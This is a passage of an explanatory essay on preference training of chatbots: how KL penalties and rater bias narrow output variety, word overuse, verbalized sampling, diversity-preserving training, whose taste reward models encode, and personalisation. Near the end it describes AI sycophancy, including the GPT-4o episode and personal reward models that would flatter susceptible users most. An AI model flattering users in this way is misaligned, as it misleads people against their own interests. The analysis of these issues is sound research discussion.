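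With a weak KL penalty, a tiny difference in score can lead a model to produce the higher-scoring option almost every time. Suppose a model is equally likely to open a note in either of two ways, and 52.5% of readers prefer the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first opening's score is 0.1 higher. The optimal policy then produces the first opening with odds of e^(0.1/β) to 1, where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

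With β = 1, the model would use the first opening 52.5% of the time, the same as the share of readers who preferred it. With β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the odds are 7.4 to 1 and the model would use it 88% of the time, even though almost half the readers preferred the other opening.

Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty further reduced the variety of responses to the same prompt, and also reduced quality, although by the reasoning above it should have preserved variety. The formula describes the result of perfect training, so it may be a poor guide to what happens during training.

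### Why familiar text wins

Narrowing could happen even if all the responses were equally good. People tend to like what is familiar and easy to read, and Zhang and colleagues argue that raters therefore favour typical text. They write the reward as

r(y) = true quality + α × log π_ref(y)

where α is the strength of the bias and π_ref, the reference model's probability, serves as a measure of how typical the text is. Putting this into the formula for the best policy multiplies π_ref by e^(α log π_ref / β), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The result is

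π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × e^(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, and the most common response gains at the expense of the rest. Take three equally good openings with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is four times β, γ is 5. The fifth powers are 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032, and dividing each by their total gives the new probabilities:

| | First opening | Second opening | Third opening | Effective number |
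|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| γ = 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 2.7 |
| γ = 5 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.4 |

This could also make different models more alike. If two companies start from these same probabilities, their models produce the same opening 38% of the time. After both companies raise them to the fifth power, the openings match 85% of the time.

To test for this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to score the more typical response as more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using one pretrained model and 0.65 using another.

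The evidence for the direction of the effect is more convincing than the estimate of its size. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clumsy sentences are improbable as well as worse, so part of α may be a reasonable preference for good prose. The estimate also uses the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole response. For a 40-token note, the bias per unit of that total would be 0.57/40, or 0.014. If β = 0.05 and ratings and rewards share a scale, γ would be about 1.3, which hardly changes the three openings.

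### "Delve" and "nuanced"

Readers have noticed that chatbots overuse certain words, most notoriously "delve." In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) asked whether human feedback causes this overuse.

In one study, two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model were each given the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and wrote the rest. One was the pretrained model and the other was the finished assistant, whose training included DPO. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained model's text and 51.4 times in the assistant's. For "underscore" as a verb, the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained model did, and it also used 813 of them more often than the human authors did.

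Juzek and Ward next tested whether people like such words. The assistant wrote hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, and Juzek and Ward selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people in countries where technology companies often hire raters, mostly in Africa. After they excluded careless participants, about 4,000 choices remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the words.

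A preference this small could still matter. By the earlier calculation, if two versions start out equally likely and one is preferred 52.4% of the time, a model trained at β = 0.05 would use that version 87% of the time.

However, the experiment didn't test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every version containing it or any of 20 other notorious words, which people had begun to react against. They also chose the most extreme pairs, which may have differed in more than vocabulary. The participants were stand-ins for Meta's raters, whose choices aren't public. The study shows that human feedback could produce this kind of overuse, but confirming that it did would require training two copies of a model identically except for the feedback.

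A preference for familiar text doesn't explain these words well, because "nuanced" was very rare in the pretrained model's abstracts. Raters may find such words impressive.

### Asking for variety

If the variety is still in the model, a different prompt may bring it out. Zhang and colleagues gave a model the opening "Without a goodbye" and published three of the stories it wrote. In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves a cold side of the bed. They then asked the model for several stories at once, each with its probability, a method they call verbalized sampling. In one of these stories, a friend announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia. In another, the last star in the universe goes out, and in a third, a DJ collapses behind his turntables.

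Their reasoning is that a request for one story draws the most typical story, while the most typical answer to a request for a set with probabilities is a varied set. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised measured diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of an ordinary request. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
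|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for five. For stories, the probabilities made the difference.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the basic method somewhat lower quality scores, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Versions that added reasoning or several rounds improved quality in the larger models.

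Tests in 2026 were less favourable to verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many right answers and found the method no better than asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for a plain list and 87.2% when asked for probabilities too. A small Llama model covered 92.4% with the plain list and 93.8% with probabilities.

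On creative tasks, verbalized sampling increases variety but often lowers quality. In *Creative Priming* (2026), it lowered the quality score from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) found that it gave the most novel text in every comparison of three models on four datasets, usually with the lowest quality. Both papers propose rival methods, so neither comparison is fully independent. But *Creative Priming* got its best combined scores by adding verbalized sampling to its own method, in which a separate model first writes a creative lead for each response.

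Simply rewording the prompt adds less variety than it first appears to. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the measured spread of meanings grew a lot. Among responses that an AI model could assign to an idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. They didn't test the quality of the responses.

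### Training for variety

Other researchers change the training so that users don't have to know a special prompt. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) measures each text's deviation, or how much it differs from the other texts written for the same prompt. It builds this measure into DPO so that the model learns more from texts that are both good and unusual.

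The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports that the trained models wrote texts that were 23% more varied, while a quality score based on Reddit fell by 5%. Given the line "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now", GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers. A much smaller Llama model trained with deviation wrote about bear princes and also wrote a supernatural story set underwater.

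In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) reward variety in a group of responses using the determinant of a table of their similarities. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0.51 at a similarity of 0.7, 0.19 at 0.9 and 0 for identical texts. A near-copy therefore adds almost nothing to the reward.

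*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) trains a model to insert a marker that switches it into a freer style, closer to a pretrained model's. Annotators found its stories more creative than the ordinary assistant's in 70.3% of cases, and the researchers report no loss of quality.

Developers may be preserving the kinds of variety that are easiest to measure. Stories can differ in words and subject, for example, but all move from grief to hope. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that story openings and emotional arcs became more uniform even under training designed to protect diversity.

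Another approach is to replace the general-purpose voice by fine-tuning a model on a single author's work. Chakrabarty and colleagues did this, and their main finding is the title of their paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Those readers evidently didn't find the quality worse. A model trained this way should sound less like other chatbots, but its stories could still be very similar to one another, since it has replaced one default style with another.

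### When sameness is a fault

Variety matters when someone asks a model for several names, jokes, ideas or story openings and plans to keep only one. A novelist who asks for ten openings gains little if all ten feature a character named Elara. She will keep only one, so a drop of a few points in average quality matters little to her if the best of the ten is better. For such uses, Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be preferable to RLHF.

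Someone who smells gas and asks what to do needs the safest instructions every time, in plain and familiar words. An original metaphor would only make them harder to follow. Even then, two chatbots that agree because they share training data may make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the advice.

The condolence note is harder to classify. The sender needs only one and will never see the others, so she loses nothing if the model always writes the same good note, but the sameness does hurt a colleague who receives three of them.

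## Whose taste does the reward carry?

A model that writes everyone the same condolence note reflects a single taste. Some of that taste comes from the raters, but the company also shapes it by telling them what to look for and choosing the prompts and responses they see. In RLAIF, the AI judge adds preferences from its own training.

### The company's instructions

OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the responses, according to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media. Internal documents showed that the project is partly about tone. The contractors are supposed to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and stop it from talking as if it were human.

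Other outlets' accounts of Cox's report add detail. According to Clubic's *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI*, a contractor sums up what the user wanted in one sentence, compares four responses, and notes at least three ways they match or miss the intended behaviour. The contractor scores each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* lists the targets as fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained, professional language. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* also lists patronising tones as a fault. ChatGPT is allowed to write "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like".

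Some users who have just lost a parent would probably be comforted if a chatbot said "I know what that's like." Contractors have to mark that reply down even if they agree that it's comforting, because it isn't true of a chatbot. The rule seems reasonable, but it is OpenAI's, and the scores will reflect it whether or not the contractors share it.

One contractor complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, according to Tom's Hardware. If a company keeps using ratings made under old guidelines, its reward model learns a mixture of the old and new ones. Anthropic had this problem in 2022, when its older harmlessness labels still rewarded evasive replies.

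### The people who rate

Working conditions also affect the ratings. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a newspaper report on the thousands of people who rate Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater described having to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. This time pressure probably strengthens raters' preference for length and tidy headings.

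Some raters don't use their own taste at all. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. The rules forbid contractors to use AI, but two of the three said people had been fired for it. To catch this, reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst.

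How much damage this does depends on how training combines the choices.

### A 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of readers prefer a condolence note in plain prose and 40% prefer an ornate one. The Bradley-Terry model turns this split into a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Suppose also that the reference model writes each kind half the time and the KL penalty weight β is 0.1. The best policy then favours the plain note by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1, so it writes plainly 98% of the time.

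| Raters who prefer plain prose | Score gap | Plain notes after training |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.405 | 98% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 88% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 45% | −0.201 | 12% |
| 40% | −0.405 | 2% |

If a company moved its rating work to another country, the share of raters who prefer plain prose could easily fall from 55% to 45%, and the company's model would go from writing mostly plain prose to mostly ornate prose.

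A few sabotaged ratings hardly matter in this example. If 5% of choices are the opposite of what the rater prefers, the plain note still wins 59% of comparisons, and the policy writes plainly 97% of the time. AI ratings with a shared bias would do far more harm. If 20% of the ratings secretly came from chatbots that always chose the ornate note, the plain note would win only 48% of comparisons, and the policy would write plainly 31% of the time.

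If 60% of readers prefer plain notes, 40% prefer ornate ones, and the model can't tell the readers apart, always writing plainly pleases 60% of them. Randomly giving readers plain notes 60% of the time and ornate ones 40% of the time pleases only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The model can do better than 60% only by finding out who prefers what. Until it does, writing plainly 98% of the time may seem unfair because it disappoints the same 40% of readers almost every time.

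### An election among responses

With more than two styles, the winner may not be the one most readers prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the version of the guidelines. They proved that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, which here is a response's average chance of beating the others.

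The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate more points the higher each voter ranks it. Add a third, gushing note to the example:

| Note | Ranking by 60% of readers | Ranking by 40% of readers | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| Ornate | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| Gushing | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

The plain note beats each of the others 60% of the time. The ornate note usually loses to the plain one but always beats the gushing one, so it has the highest average win rate and the reward model scores it highest. Without the gushing note, the plain one would have scored highest. The developer can therefore change the winner by choosing which responses to compare.

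The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often. It also assumes a reward model that can give any response any score, with a small penalty on large scores. Real comparisons are mostly between responses the policy tends to write, so the outcome also depends on how often each pair appears.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters in a Borda count can gain by misstating their preferences. If the 60% who like plain prose pretended to prefer the gushing note to the ornate one, the ornate note's average would fall to 40%, the gushing note's would rise to 50%, and the plain note would win. Few paid raters would care enough about condolence notes to do this, but people with strong views on politics or religion might.

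Because comparisons don't record the strength of a preference, a minority with a lot at stake can lose out. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of students are well off, and mentioning the grant lowers each well-off student's benefit by 1 point and raises each poorer student's by 20. Mentioning it then adds 3.2 points per student on average, but loses 80% of comparisons.

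Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit. Such a method can rank responses correctly by average benefit in some cases, for example if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every response. Asking people for scores would help only if they all used the scale in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

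### How often readers disagree

Whose taste the reward carries matters mainly because readers often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections of comparisons in which several people judged every pair. Annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and in 24% in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. These figures leave out pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference, so indifference doesn't explain the disagreement.

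The researchers then looked for the causes in a sample from each collection. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, formatting to 20% and 32%, aesthetic taste to 14% and 22%, and mistakes in the responses to 14% and 24%. The samples were small, and a disagreement could have several causes, but most of the annotators who disagreed clearly weren't just being careless.

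Developers often discard this information. They usually train on the majority's choice, and the original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement. One reward model in the study predicted scores on a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores for two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 when they had strong, opposing preferences. Training a policy on these scores would therefore push it almost as strongly toward one side of a dispute as toward a unanimous choice.

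To study who disagrees with whom, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses without guidelines on what makes a response good. Before starting, they rated how important various qualities were to them, from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and most people agreed about their importance, but there was little agreement about more subjective qualities, such as creativity.

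The ranking of the models depended on who was asked. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, and a small Mistral model rose seven among those in Africa. In the US sample, the most popular model was the participant's first choice only 45% of the time. Since people usually chose among four responses, this is still a clear lead. If the three rivals were equally strong, the favourite would have a 71% chance of beating any one of them under the Bradley-Terry model.

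People also marked responses down for phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." Raters without instructions may therefore favour a more human-sounding chatbot than OpenAI's guidelines allow. However, the models date from 2023, and participants were encouraged to raise controversial subjects, where such phrases can seem evasive. Kirk and colleagues expected more disagreement on those subjects than on ordinary requests.

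### Responses that nobody was offered

Raters can't express a preference for a kind of reply they never see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, raters can choose only among those, and their choices give the reward model no data on this preference.

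The researchers, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday requests. The researchers had prepared three of the responses. Two expressed opposite values, such as religion or tradition versus secular reasoning, or security versus self-expression, and the third was balanced. The fourth response came unedited from a Llama model. Preferences varied widely within every country.

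The 21 language models they tested varied much less. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the side of secular reasoning and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. The exact share is uncertain because an AI judge classified the models' responses, and it was right on 80% to 91% of cases with known labels. The two contrasts concern values more than prose, but they are unavoidable in a condolence note, where "he is in my prayers" will comfort one family and bother another.

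Asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values", instead of sampling four separately, raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%. Training on such sets also made a model easier to steer toward any of the values, and worked much better than training on separate responses from 21 models. The researchers then used this prompting method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the five countries.

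### Experts and other readers

A company also has to decide whether to hire trained readers. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of AI imitations of well-known authors, readers trained in creative writing strongly preferred human writers' passages to those a chatbot wrote from a prompt alone, while other readers were divided. Both groups liked the AI's passages more after it was fine-tuned on an author's books. The gap between trained and other readers therefore depends on the text, and it may be widest for the default chatbot style.

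Experts and non-experts also disagreed about the translation systems ranked in 2022 and about OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Experts may recognize writing habits that a casual reader is seeing for the first time. That makes them useful judges of a novel, whose readers will meet the same habits for 300 pages, but not obviously better judges of a condolence note that a colleague will read once.

### The AI judge's upbringing

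An AI judge has usually gone through preference training, so a developer who uses one takes on a taste shaped by another company's raters and guidelines, often without having seen the guidelines. A rubric can correct this taste only on the points it mentions. Using a second company's model as judge may not help much either. The 21 models in the Meta survey leaned the same way in their writing, and if models judge as they write, their judgments would lean that way too.

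AI judges also hide disagreement among people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the judges consistently pick a winner even when people are split over which response is better. This penalises a model that asks a clarifying question when a request is unclear.

### Predicting a spread of opinion

One answer is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' simplest version, the model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that A beats B is

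P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An ornate note that some people love and others hate should get a large σ, because it sometimes beats excellent notes and sometimes loses to poor ones. One pair of notes isn't enough to show this. A 60–40 split fits a mean difference of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 just as well as a difference of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10.

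They tested the method on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When the model was trained on the combined data, without labels for the two sets of instructions, it estimated that the text itself accounted for 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict a spread of scores, using every annotator's choice instead of the majority's. These models distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones better than standard reward models did, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

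The developer still has to decide what to do about a disputed response. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training on a score near the bottom of the predicted range, to avoid responses that some raters would strongly dislike. On prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, one reward model used this way scored the harmful reply higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. This caution makes sense for safety, but applied to style it would probably favour the stiff, inoffensive condolence note over the warm one.

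### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each group of readers. If one policy has to serve both groups in the 60–40 example, the developer could train it to raise the satisfaction of whichever group is worse off. The policy would then write half its notes plainly and please each group half the time. Average satisfaction would be 50%, compared with 60% if it always wrote plainly.

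Training a separate policy for each group avoids this problem only if the groups differ in taste. Nationality seems a poor way to group people, since the Meta survey found a substantial share of participants on each side of both contrasts in every country.

A personal reward model goes further. Few users will make thousands of comparisons, so the developer can train shared scores for qualities such as warmth, plainness and brevity, and learn only how much weight each user gives them:

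personal reward = w₁ × warmth + w₂ × plainness + w₃ × brevity

A few choices can give a rough estimate of three weights. But the weights may depend on the occasion, because someone who likes blunt work emails may still want a gentle condolence note.

Companies already use some personal information. In 2025, Jin and colleagues gave their model a summary of each user's preferences. Project Lily's contractors see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which can include the user's interests and location. This helps a contractor judge what that user would want, but it somewhat reduces the user's privacy.

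The simplest option is to let users choose a style from a menu or describe it in words. Their preferences then don't have to be inferred from past behaviour, and they can see what they have chosen. But people may not know what they like until they read it. In PRISM, the qualities that participants called important beforehand correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. Kirk and colleagues caution that the design of the task may partly explain this.

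### When personal taste includes flattery

Personalisation could make sycophancy worse. A reward model trained on everyone's choices rewards flattery equally for all users. A personal one would reward it more for users who enjoy it and less for those who can't stand it, so the people most easily swayed by flattery would get the most of it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

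Kirk and colleagues point out more generally that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests, as when people want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence of harm. One possible safeguard is to personalise only qualities such as length, formality and layout, and to reward accuracy and candour in the same way for everyone. Warmth is a matter of style, but it is hard to place in this scheme because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer also made them less accurate.

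A user who always rewards praise for her drafts might be told that her stiff condolence note is perfect, and send it.
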